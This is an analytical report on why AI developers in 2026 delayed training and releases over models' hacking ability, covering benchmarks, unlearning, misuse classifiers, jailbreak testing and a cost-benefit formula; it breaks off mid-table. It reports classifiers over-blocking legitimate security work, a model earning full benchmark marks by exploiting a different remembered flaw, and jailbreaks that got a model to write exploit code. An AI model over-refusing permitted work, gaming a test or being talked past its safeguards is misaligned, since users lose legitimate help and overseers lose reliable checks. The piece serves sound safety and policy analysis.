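Like Johnson, Nolan (2026) confused the delay to training with the pause on releases. The headline was *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, but the text described a delay to training. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, distinguished the two. The mistake matters because a reader of Johnson's article could expect a release in January, which is the earliest that Anthropic planned to start pretraining the next model. Anthropic had set no release date for its finished models, which it was holding until it had better classifiers.

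Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, thought the delay would matter much less. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, he cited the group's model, which suggests that it would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thought this was a slight underestimate. The two assessments can both be right. Anthropic may lose a good part of its lead over a rival in six weeks, but its researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime, so the next model may start later and still make up most of the lost time.

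A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong forum post asked whether this was a real delay. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and moved its computers on to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Amodei's paragraph doesn't rule this out. But other changes at Anthropic are harder to explain as routine. According to Nolan, the company had moved dozens of technical staff, most from teams that build its models, to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others.

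Anthropic also announced a trial that would delay internal use of future models. After training a model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using the model in research to make later models more capable. Lifland estimated that if Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait, it would slow AI development more than the six-week delay and put off the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks.

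### Which delays were over hacking ability alone

Hacking comes up in nearly all of these decisions, but it was seldom the only reason. The last column of the table assesses whether the company would have gone ahead with an otherwise identical model that was worse at hacking.

| Case | What had to wait | Length | What ended the wait, or would end it | Over hacking ability alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
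| Mythos class | General release | 63 days from the announcement | Anthropic judged its safeguards strong enough | Nearly |
| OpenAI's training after the break-in | Reinforcement learning | Two weeks; largest run until 28 August | Stricter security and monitoring | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | General release and some internal work | At most 27 days from the announcement | OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient | Nearly |
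| GPT-6.1 Astra | General release | Open-ended or cancelled | Better conduct | No |
| GLM-5.3 | Publication of the weights | About two weeks | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic's release pause | New frontier models | No end date | Better misuse classifiers | Probably not |
| Anthropic's limit on internal use | Full use by staff | No length given | More testing, better monitoring and controls | Unclear |
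| Anthropic's next model | Pretraining | At least six weeks | Better protection of the weights, better alignment | No |

GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of a model delayed solely because of its cyber capability. OpenAI worried about misbehaviour as well as misuse, but it was already selling GPT-5.6 Sol, which was worse at hacking than Astra and broke rules more often in the company's tests. Astra's greater hacking ability must therefore have been the reason for the delay.

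It is harder to say that Mythos was delayed solely because of its cyber capability, because Anthropic also added protection against biological misuse before June. If the cyber safeguards had been ready in May and the biological ones had not, the company might have waited for both. But biological risk alone seems unlikely to have delayed the model for long. Anthropic dealt with it by diverting most biology questions to a weaker model, so it didn't first have to learn to tell dangerous questions from harmless ones.

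It is harder to tell whether cyber capability alone led to Anthropic's pause on new releases in November. The misuse classifiers on Fable 5 covered biology, chemistry and distillation as well as hacking, and Amodei wrote that the classifiers needed improvement without singling any out. If only the cyber classifier fell short, this would be a third delay over hacking ability, and possibly the longest.

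Rumours also circulated in late November that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat the encryption that protects data on the internet. Nolan reported that the company had not confirmed them and that some experts thought the claims were overblown. Amodei wrote that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay to pretraining. A discovery about what a model can do is not strictly an incident, so his statement does not rule out the rumour. But the reasons he gave, the security of the weights and the model's alignment, would apply to any very capable model, including one that was poor at breaking encryption.

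## Whether the skill can be removed or blocked instead

Anthropic and OpenAI both ended their main delays of 2026 by making the hacking skill harder to access, without removing it. A developer that could remove the skill, or block it reliably from the first day, would have no reason to delay the rest of the model. Researchers have removed narrow facts and particular pieces of code from models, but nobody seems to have shown publicly that the same methods can remove hacking skill from a frontier model. Blocking has worked better, though it also stops a good deal of legitimate security work.

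### How closely hacking follows coding

Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, is the nearest thing to an experiment on entanglement. Anthropic did not deliberately train it on security tasks, and its largest improvements over Opus 4.8 were in programming, computer use and long office tasks, but it also became far better at hacking. The table compares both models with Mythos 5, all with safeguards off.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
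|---|---|---|---|
| Entry points where the model at least caused a memory crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Complete takeovers in the same test | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Attempts that produced a working Firefox exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| Complete exploits for flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 2 | 99 | 132 |

The first two rows come from a test on about 830 entry points into open-source programs, in which the model got no hints about where the flaw was. The model started the Firefox test with crashes that an earlier model had found, and the Chrome test with known flaws and their patches.

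Opus 5 found flaws almost as often as Mythos 5 but turned fewer of them into exploits. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), the source of the Chrome test, found a similar gap in eight publicly available models, which routinely triggered crashes but rarely managed to run code of their choice. As with Opus 4.6, programming skill brought the ability to find flaws sooner than the ability to build exploits.

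SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic presented this lag as a deliberate outcome of not training Opus 5 on offensive tasks. That may be part of the reason, but Mythos Preview became very good at exploits without such training. Opus 5 also gained the skill without it, producing 99 complete Chrome exploits compared with 2 for the previous generation. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, judged an early version of Opus 5 about as capable as Mythos 5 at attacking small, weakly defended networks once inside them.

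Comparisons across many models are less clear. *TOSSS* (2026) tested 14 models on choosing secure code over code with a known flaw. Three successive versions in one model family scored 0.752, 0.808 and 0.864 on C and C++ programs, which is consistent with security skill rising with general ability. But models specialized in coding did not necessarily do well. Because recognizing safer code is very different from breaking into a system, this is only weak evidence that a developer could separate security skill from coding skill.

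### Filtering the training data

The most direct way to keep a model ignorant of a subject is to delete documents about it before pretraining. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tried this with text related to biological threats. The filtered models lacked the dangerous knowledge. They also resisted attempts to restore it through further training, which matters most for open-weight models.

Filtering did not work as well for other kinds of harm. When researchers removed toxic text from the training data, the resulting models did not consistently resist later tampering, and some were easier to trick than unfiltered ones. *Deep Ignorance* suggests this is because filtering can suppress precise knowledge from a small share of the documents but may not suppress a broad tendency.

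Hacking skill looks more like the second kind. Deleting exploit write-ups and the source code of known malware from the training data would probably remove some specialist tricks. But a model can learn to notice a missing check like the one in Unbox from the same millions of ordinary programs and bug fixes that teach it to program. Opus 5's scores jumped without targeted training, which also suggests that hacking skill can come from general training.

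Filtering also depends on accurate labels, and *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested a way to cope with bad ones. During training, its method steers what the model learns from unwanted documents into a reserved set of parameters, which the developer can delete afterwards. The experiment removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. The method removed more biology for a given loss of other knowledge than filtering did, whether the filter excluded only biology articles or also those on medicine, chemistry and earth science. Unlabelled biology articles mostly changed the reserved parameters too, so deleting those parameters also removed much of the biology that the labels had missed.

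This is probably the most promising idea for limiting hacking skill, since nobody could label every relevant file. But it still assumes that the unwanted knowledge can be separated from the rest. An article on cell division is clearly biology, but a lesson on how programs handle memory is as much about hacking as programming.

### Unlearning

Unlearning means changing a finished model so that it loses something it has learned. If it worked, developers could apply it after discovering that a model was dangerous, without paying to train it again. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), this is difficult because a model's knowledge is spread across many parameters and mixed with other knowledge, so there is no single part to delete.

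Most experiments on hacking test what a model knows rather than what it can do. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) trained a model to do badly on questions about offensive security while still doing well on questions about ordinary computing. The offensive security score fell greatly, with minimal effect on ordinary computing or on a broad test of general knowledge, so on this measure the two subjects can be separated fairly easily.

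Other results are less encouraging. *AGT^AO* (2026) compared unlearning methods on a model with 7 billion parameters. In one example, about how Windows stores passwords, the model produced a jumble of keywords after one method was applied. After several others, it still revealed the central fact, that the password had more than 15 characters. The study's own method produced a fluent refusal, but a refusal doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. *Beyond Single-Value Metrics* (2025) tested several methods for removing the ability to help with cyberattacks from two models of similar size, and found that the overall score could fall while particular pieces of critical knowledge survived unnoticed.

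Experiments on code are more relevant to entanglement. *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (2025) applied existing unlearning methods to programming models and found that the models became practically unusable for writing code. It proposed a gentler method that lowers the probability of the unwanted code while preserving the relative probabilities of the model's other outputs.

*UNBIND* (2026), from Shandong University, did better still, cutting the reproduction of chosen pieces of code by 97.3% to 99.1% in tests on two models, by one measure of similarity to the original. The models lost very little coding ability, solving at most two fewer problems on one standard programming test and six fewer on another. But the method makes models forget particular programs, as a developer might want after a copyright claim, and a model that can no longer reproduce one program can still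 detect a missing length check in another.

UNBIND also leaves the model's parameters unchanged and adjusts its internal activity while it runs. This suits a company that keeps the model on its own servers, because anyone with the files could run the model without the adjustment and immediately recover the suppressed code.

To test convincingly whether hacking skill can be removed, researchers would need to start with a model that can build exploits, remove that ability, and measure how much programming skill the model loses. They would then measure how much further training it takes for the model to build exploits again. No such test on a frontier model seems to have been published.

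### Anthropic's attempt with Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic tried to lower hacking ability relative to other skills in Claude Opus 4.7, a commercial model it released in April 2026, the week after announcing Mythos Preview. It wrote that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities". The model was better than Opus 4.6 at programming, especially on the hardest tasks.

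ITPro took the statement to mean that Anthropic had actively toned down the skill. The results fit this reading but don't establish it. Opus 4.7 improved at programming but not at hacking, which is what a developer would hope to see from successful suppression. On CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws, it scored 73.1%, compared with 73.8% for Opus 4.6 and 83.1% for Mythos Preview. The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, also judged its cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6.

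But Anthropic did not describe its method or compare Opus 4.7 with a version trained without the suppression. Without it, the hacking score might have stayed flat or risen a lot. CyberGym was also becoming too easy to separate strong models, so Anthropic had dropped it by July. The Opus 4.7 results therefore don't show whether suppression works, how much of the skill it removes, or whether the drop in programming ability would be acceptable for a model as strong as Mythos Preview.

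### How developers block the skill

Trained refusals are the simplest block. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, which use requests written to get around this training, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison probably overstates Astra's advantage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the prompts came from attacker models instructed to get past earlier OpenAI models, so those models did badly. But half the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to train Astra, which makes it less likely that Astra had just learned to recognize familiar attacks.

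An attacker who gets a refusal can also try again. If every attempt had an independent 91.5% chance of refusal, the chance that ten attempts in a row all failed would be only about 41%. Real attempts are not independent, but a refusal rate that sounds high can still be too low to stop a persistent attacker. The 91.5% figure comes from OpenAI's jailbreak tests, which covered the model alone, without the product's other safeguards.

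Misuse classifiers are the next layer. On Opus 5, a small detector monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a second language model, which helps decide whether to block it. OpenAI uses a similar system for Astra. In higher-risk uses, a detector can pause an answer partway through while a separate system checks whether it is harmful.

Account checks add information that a single request doesn't contain. An attacker can split a break-in into steps that each look harmless and spread them over several sessions or accounts. OpenAI can make Astra stricter with accounts that look risky, and can also suspend or ban them. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that run across many requests.

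Fable 5's routing sends flagged requests about hacking to Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. A flagged user therefore gets no more help than a model already on sale could give, and someone with a harmless question still gets a usable answer. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 with this routing performed about as well on cyber tasks as Opus 4.8, while Mythos 5 was far ahead. When the classifier recognizes the request, routing comes close to separating cyber skill from general ability, which attempts to remove the skill have not achieved.

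### How well the blocks hold

Developers worry most about a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Before Fable 5's launch, outsiders who were offered rewards for finding one spent over 1,000 hours looking and found none. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short first test. In tests of Opus 5, one contractor spent roughly 100 hours and completed one of Anthropic's sample attack tasks, using a method that Anthropic did not expect to work on other tasks. Two other contractors completed none.

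Four outside companies tested Astra and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. In its own searches, OpenAI found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and then added protections against them. Its testers had an advantage over real attackers because they could read the model's reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules.

These are good results, but 1,000 hours is only about half a year's work for one person. A well-funded criminal group could put in that many hours in a few weeks. The tests support releasing the model with safeguards if the developer keeps looking for jailbreaks and can respond quickly when somebody finds one.

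The dispute over Fable 5 in June shows how hard it can be to judge how serious a safeguard failure is. The US government ordered the model's suspension after Amazon researchers got it to identify several flaws and, for one of them, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration. If so, the bypass gave attackers nothing they could not already get elsewhere.

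Building safeguards of this quality takes staff as well as time. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them by moving people from other teams. A developer that moved people before it had finished the model might need a shorter delay or none.

### The legitimate work that blocking stops

A developer can make a classifier miss fewer attacks by letting it block more harmless requests. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, and it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

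Fable 5's classifiers are designed to stop all users from using the model for malware and ransomware, which few defenders need. They are also designed to block penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a system with its owner's permission, along with bug bounty work and exploit development. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders do these things every day, but attackers can make the same requests, and the company wanted better ways to tell the two groups apart before allowing this work. The classifiers also block a large fraction of lower-risk work, such as looking for flaws that other tools can already find.

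Some blocks went well beyond this. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM, wrote that Fable 5 rejected even a request to read a blog post, SC Media reported. Matt Suiche, another security researcher, found that asking it to "write secure code" set off the safeguards. Anthropic's figure of fewer than 5% of sessions is an average over all users. Most of them presumably never mention security, so the share must be much higher for people who work in security.

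After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the reported technique, which it considered low-risk. The classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

Anthropic reversed some of this with Opus 5 in July. It allowed all users to search for flaws in source code, the readable form of a program, but continued to block searches in compiled programs, which are much harder to read. It reasoned that defenders usually have their own source code and attackers often don't. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic expected about 85% fewer interventions than on Fable 5. In Anthropic's own tests, the new classifiers still caught nearly as large a share of harmful requests.

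The distinction works less well for open-source software. Anyone can read Unbox's source code, so an attacker can use Opus 5 to look for flaws just as the volunteers can. The attacker would then have to build the exploit without Opus 5 or get past the classifiers. Anthropic is relying on the gap between finding a flaw and exploiting it, which may narrow as models improve.

OpenAI has published figures on how much its blocks limit defenders. With the default safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a proof-of-concept exploit, compared with 92% with trusted access through Daybreak Blue. Such exploits show that a flaw is real and help maintainers decide how urgently to fix it. On simulated attacks for security testing, Astra completed 7.4% with the default safeguards and 76.9% with trusted access. Defenders get most of the skill only once they are approved, which is a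 strong argument for verifying them quickly.

A developer can also give defenders a model's results without giving them access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes services that return only a particular output, such as a patch or a security alert. This gives a malicious customer much less opportunity to steer the model towards an attack. The volunteers behind Unbox could receive a fix this way without anyone having to decide whether to trust them with a model that can build exploits.

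### Why blocking fails for open-weight models

Classifiers, account checks and routing run on the developer's servers, so someone who downloads an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3 can run it without them. The downloaded model still has its trained refusals, but the user can remove them with further training. The developer can't ban the user, fix a jailbreak after release or switch the model off.

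A developer that wants to publish its model's files has to rely on removal, the method with the weakest evidence that it works on hacking skill. If removal fails, the developer can publish the model with the skill intact or keep the files private. A delay does not make the files less dangerous, so it helps only if defenders use the time to fix the flaws the model would find.

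## How hacking ability is tested and what the tests can show

Nobody has shown how to remove hacking skill from a strong model, and blocks on using it can fail, so the case for a delay depends on how dangerous the skill is. Developers and outside testers have to measure that danger before release. Their simplest tests use software flaws already found and fixed. Others use simulated company networks, and in the most realistic tests the model attacks current software in a laboratory.

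### Known flaws

CyberGym is a collection of 1,507 flaws from 188 real software projects. For each flaw, the model gets the unpatched code and a description of the flaw, and has to write an input that crashes the program. The crash counts only if the same input doesn't crash the patched version. A file that crashed a mail server in this way would be a complete success on the test, although an attacker who wanted to read the mail would still have most of the work to do.

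Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 on this test is about 9 percentage points using the older model's revised score, or 16.5 points using the 66.6% given by the certification company AI CERTs. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, and it suspects that the best models are already close to the highest achievable score. The instructions do not make clear that the model must use the flaw it was given, and Anthropic reports that leading models cause a crash of some kind over 95% of the time. Some of the recorded failures may therefore be crashes through a different flaw, which would still be useful to an attacker.

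*ExploitBench* continues where CyberGym stops. It uses 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, Edge and many other programs. The model gets the vulnerable source code, a short description, the patch and the usual debugging tools, and has 300 turns to build an exploit. Automatic checks record progress in 16 steps, grouped into five levels. The table shows the number of flaws on which each model reached each level in the main version of the test, counting the best of three attempts.

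| Level reached | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the flawed code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 24 | 27 | 37 |
| Gained some control inside V8's sandbox | 12 | 13 | 35 |
| Reached beyond the sandbox | 0 | 2 | 21 |
| Ran code of its own choice | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Average cost of one attempt | $30 | $51 | $204 |

The sandbox is a walled-off area of memory that is supposed to contain an attack. Mythos Preview escaped it for half of the flaws, and Opus 4.7 never did. At three attempts per flaw, Mythos Preview's 18 complete exploits cost about $1,400 each. Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits such an exploit against the version of V8 in use.

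The model sees the patch, so it is in the same position as an attacker who compares the old version of Unbox with the new one. The results are therefore most relevant to the 180 days in which the hospital had not yet replaced its server. They are not evidence that a model can discover flaws. The test also leaves out work a real attacker would have to do, such as getting past security software or attacking a target whose exact version is unknown. The benchmark's creators warn against treating its scores as the success rate of real attacks.

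Cheng and colleagues report a similar jump on a larger set of 898 known flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and other programs. With some standard protections switched off and a two-hour limit, Mythos Preview exploited 157 and Opus 4.6 exploited 15. Perhaps a third of the flaws can't be exploited in this way, so Mythos Preview succeeded on about a quarter of those that can.

### Simulated company networks

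A real break-in usually takes more than one exploit. An intruder has to look around the network, collect passwords, move from one machine to another and recover from mistakes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether a model can do this on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Testers give the model access to the network and tell it to attack. A full takeover requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

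Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level puzzles, each of which tests a single skill. No model could solve these puzzles before April 2025.

AISI then tested a newer version of the same model. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (AISI, 2026) reports that this version took over The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. The earlier version had failed on Cooling Tower. A developer that keeps training a model after testing it could therefore release a noticeably more dangerous version than the one it tested.

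These networks are easier targets than most companies. Nobody defends them, they lack common security tools, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. The attack also starts from inside the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could take over small, weakly defended networks once it had been given access, but could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. However, AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, and the model's performance was still improving at that limit, so an attacker who used more tokens might get further than the model did in these tests.

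*Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, gives some evidence on how a stronger model might fare against defenders. On ten long attack scenarios, Astra succeeded 59% of the time on average, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But on a separate set of short evasion tasks, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. If evasion decides whether an intruder lasts long enough to do damage, Astra's advantage over Sol could be much smaller in a monitored network than in an undefended one.

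Tests of this kind also quickly become too easy for new models. AISI estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate drops below 80%. In February 2026 it calculated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the trend by so much that AISI could not measure them properly. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, even with a tight limit on tokens, so the longest task it could have handled is unknown.

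### Attacks on real software

Anthropic had the same problem in April, when it decided to withhold Mythos Preview. No public benchmark for building exploits was hard enough to measure the model, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, and the *ExploitBench* results came out more than a month after the decision. Anthropic had instead tested the model by telling it to search real software for new flaws and write exploits for them. Anthropic reported that in one case the model combined four flaws into an attack that escaped both a browser's sandbox and the operating system's.

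Testing a model on new flaws in software that people use daily is much more realistic than a benchmark. But Anthropic picked its best examples, which show that the model can succeed but not how often. That may be enough for a decision about one model, since a single exploit for a major browser could do a great deal of harm. It is less useful for comparing two models or deciding whether a new one has crossed a capability threshold.

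Irregular's FrontierCyber suite sets 226 goals on current software and devices, with no planted flaws and no known route to the goal. Astra achieved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 34. Irregular had sorted the goals by expected difficulty, and Astra achieved 63% of the easy ones, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. Both models did better on the hard goals than on the medium ones, so experts evidently have trouble predicting which goals will be hard for a model. Neither model achieved any of the seven goals in the top group, called Elite.

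Astra's successes also varied widely in their value to an attacker. One was a new flaw in a widely used database system that let Astra run commands on the server. Another was in a browser, but the testers had switched off its sandbox, so an attacker would have needed a second flaw to take over an ordinary user's computer. A third let an app on an up-to-date phone change and delete text messages that it was only allowed to read.

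### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for dangerous cyber capability, High and Critical. A model is High if it removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. Critical is much more demanding because the targets must be hardened, meaning their makers have added protections specifically to make exploitation difficult. A model can qualify as Critical if it is able to build zero-day exploits at every level of severity for many such systems.

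OpenAI began with *ExploitBench*, on which Astra scored 100%, even at the setting that gave it the least time to reason. OpenAI treated the score with caution because most of the flaws in the benchmark had been public for some time, and Astra might have learned about them in training, a problem known as contamination. OpenAI describes a case in which Astra failed to exploit the 2023 flaw it was given, but received full marks under the scoring rules because it recalled and exploited another published flaw in the same old version of V8.

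The benchmark's creators tried to prevent cheating from memory. Their grader changes hidden values on every run, so an answer copied from a published exploit fails, as 429 submissions in the main test did. The precaution doesn't help when a model remembers a different flaw and builds a working exploit for it. The perfect score also doesn't show that Astra had failed to exploit the 2023 flaw. According to Cheng and colleagues, Mythos Preview wrote an unusually reliable exploit for that flaw, using a plan that one of the benchmark's creators had considered and dismissed as too complex. So a model with a lower total could still be better at exploiting a particular flaw.

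To avoid contamination, OpenAI collected 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. OpenAI reports that Astra managed to run its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while producing far fewer tokens. Some of Astra's exploits used the two zero-days that OpenAI later reported to the maintainers. The test was supposed to measure work on known flaws, so this makes the result harder to compare with other scores, but it is stronger evidence of danger than if Astra had used only known flaws. In another test, on 22 pieces of software similar to some that OpenAI uses internally, Astra broke into 10 and Sol into one. All but one of the flaws in that test were zero-days.

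The evidence closest to the definition of Critical came from a test run by OpenAI's security experts. They gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to find new flaws and break in. Astra could use the web and run up to 64 copies of itself. The experts watched for safety and checked the results, but they were not allowed to suggest ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack, though the experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra adapted the attack to the public version in another 12 hours. The user only had to open a single file for the attack to work.

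In a similar test on a hardened operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine within 12 hours. The flaw it exploited is useful mainly in the second stage of an attack, because an attacker would already need an account on the machine.

OpenAI rated Astra Critical, although the definition refers to many hardened systems and OpenAI described complete attacks on two. Irregular saw no success against any fully hardened target. These results may not conflict, since having a browser's source code, 64 copies of the model and 41 hours gives Astra a much better chance of success than most test conditions do. OpenAI and Irregular may also use "hardened" differently. The rating required judgement, and a company that wanted to release Astra early could have argued that attacks on two systems did not meet the definition.

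In August, OpenAI delayed Astra on a weaker finding, that it could no longer rule out the Critical level. That seems to be the right standard for starting a delay, because the better evidence took weeks to collect. But future models will meet this standard easily if tests keep becoming too easy for them, since it is hard to rule out greater ability when a model gets every question right.

### How exceptional Mythos Preview was

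Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview in June 2026 to see whether Anthropic had exaggerated. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of them on building exploits, into a single index and compared the model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. If the trend had continued, leading models would have reached Mythos Preview's level around November 2026, with the interval running from July 2026 to May 2027.

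Some critics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests. Epoch AI traced this partly to testers who had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5 in capability, and partly to benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum. The harder benchmarks released in May showed a clear difference between the two models.

Epoch AI was much less sure about how good models are at finding flaws. It knew of no public benchmark that was still hard enough to measure this, so it counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organizations disclosed. The total was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing was funding this kind of search with credits at the time. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much money running them.

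The maintainers of curl, a program that moves data between computers and runs on billions of devices, had already searched their code with several AI tools before Mythos Preview was used on it. Mythos Preview reported five flaws, of which only one was real, and it was minor. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that the model was better at finding flaws than earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was probably about as good as an elite researcher at finding flaws, but that earlier models were already very good. Mythos Preview may have been more useful in practice because it raised fewer false alarms and was better at identifying which flaws were serious.

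### Why it matters whether a model finds flaws or exploits them

Stanislav Fort, in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* (2026), argues that defenders mostly need the ability to find flaws. The volunteers behind Unbox can add the missing check without knowing how anyone would use the flaw to take over a server, and attackers then have one fewer flaw to use. On this view, a developer has much better reason to restrict exploit writing than the search for flaws, because defenders would lose far less.

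Fort founded AISLE, a company that sells a system that uses widely available models to find software flaws, so he benefits if people believe that Mythos is unnecessary. He does have public evidence. In an April 2026 release of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, the maintainers credited AISLE with finding five flaws and Anthropic with one, which AISLE had also reported. This doesn't show that AISLE's system is better overall, since Anthropic may have spent far less effort on OpenSSL.

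In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (2026), Fort also reports testing small models on the flaws that Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos Preview. He showed eight models the one function that contained a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, which is like handing someone the page of Unbox's code with the missing check. All eight spotted the flaw, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens. When he gave seven models the patched function, only one consistently recognized that it was safe. The others would have sent the volunteers reports about a flaw that no longer existed. On a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, only one small model worked out the whole problem.

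These experiments support a narrower claim than the one in Fort's title. Cheap models can recognize many flaws once directed to the right place, and a good system around the model can direct it there and filter out false alarms. The ability to find flaws is therefore a poor reason to delay a whole model, since attackers can already buy much of that ability and a delay would keep a better version from defenders.

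Exploit writing is a stronger reason for delay, partly because fewer models can do it. Also, an attacker whose model is good only at writing exploits can work from published patches and attack any owner who hasn't installed them. Mythos Preview's *ExploitBench* results are evidence of this ability.

However, defenders who can't get exploits lose a way to prioritize fixes as well as proof that a flaw is real. Epoch AI notes that Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, two companies that tried Mythos Preview, found that it could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. This helped them decide which minor flaws to fix first. Restricting exploit writing to vetted defenders would keep most of this benefit, if the vetted group includes small projects like Unbox as well as large companies.

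### From skill to damage

Every test so far measures what a model can do when someone gives it a task, with the safeguards off or relaxed. A developer considering a delay needs to know how much extra harm releasing the model would cause. That depends on how many malicious people would use it, how often they would get past the safeguards, how many of them would have failed without it, how quickly their victims would notice, and how much damage each successful attack would do.

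OpenAI came closest to addressing this with its scenarios for severe harm, which include an exploit that spreads by itself between widely used systems, disruption of industrial plants or other critical infrastructure, and a breach of international financial systems that costs billions of dollars. For each scenario, the company assessed whether Astra would reduce the skill, time or money an attacker needs. This is a sensible way to connect abilities with harm, but estimating expected damage would also require the probability of each scenario with and without Astra.

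One benchmark gives its results in dollars. Cheng and colleagues had models attack 12 smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency, in a simulation. Mythos Preview stole $35 million, about $15 million more than the next best model. But real thieves had already robbed all 12 contracts, so the model would have added to the losses only by attacking earlier or taking more. Otherwise, any extra damage would have to come from contracts that human thieves had missed, and the test didn't include any.

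*When AI leaves the lab* (2026), a UK government article on using AI to defend the government's own systems, warns that a high benchmark score does not necessarily carry over to real use. Astra achieved about two and a half times as many of Irregular's goals as GPT-5.6 Sol, but releasing it without safeguards would not necessarily cause two and a half times as much damage. The damage could grow by less if defenders usually notice intruders early, since most of the added skill might then be wasted, or by far more if a few thousand criminals could run Astra cheaply against every unpatched server they can find.

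## A model of when a delay is worth its cost

Nobody can yet say how much damage releasing a given model would do, but a simple formula can show which estimates matter most to the decision and how large they would have to be to justify a delay. It compares releasing a finished model today with releasing it after a delay. The values in the table and the worked cases based on them are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
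|---|---|---|
| L | Months until attackers can get comparable hacking skill elsewhere | 6 |
| h | Monthly harm if the developer releases the model with no safeguards | $1 billion |
| b₀ | Share of that harm that today's safeguards block | 60% |
| b₁ | Share that safeguards block after the delay | 90% |
| d | Length of the delay in months, no longer than L | 2 |
| F | Later harm avoided because defenders fixed more flaws | $0.3 billion |
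| v | Value that defenders and other users lose in each month of delay | $0.8 billion |

If the developer releases the model today, the safeguards let through a share 1 − b₀ of the harm each month, which adds up to h(1 − b₀)L. After month L the model adds no further harm, because attackers can do the same damage with something else. If the developer waits, the model does no harm during the delay and h(1 − b₁)(L − d) between its release and month L. Subtracting the second total from the first gives the harm avoided, and adding F and subtracting the users' losses gives the whole formula:

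**Net gain = h[(1 − b₀)d + (b₁ − b₀)(L − d)] + F − vd**

The term with d inside the square brackets is the harm that would have got past today's safeguards during the delay, and the term with L − d is the extra harm that the better safeguards stop afterwards.

### Three worked cases

| Billions of dollars | Two-month delay, L = 6 | Five-month delay, L = 6 | Two-month delay, L = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
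| Harm avoided during the delay | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Harm avoided by better safeguards | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0 |
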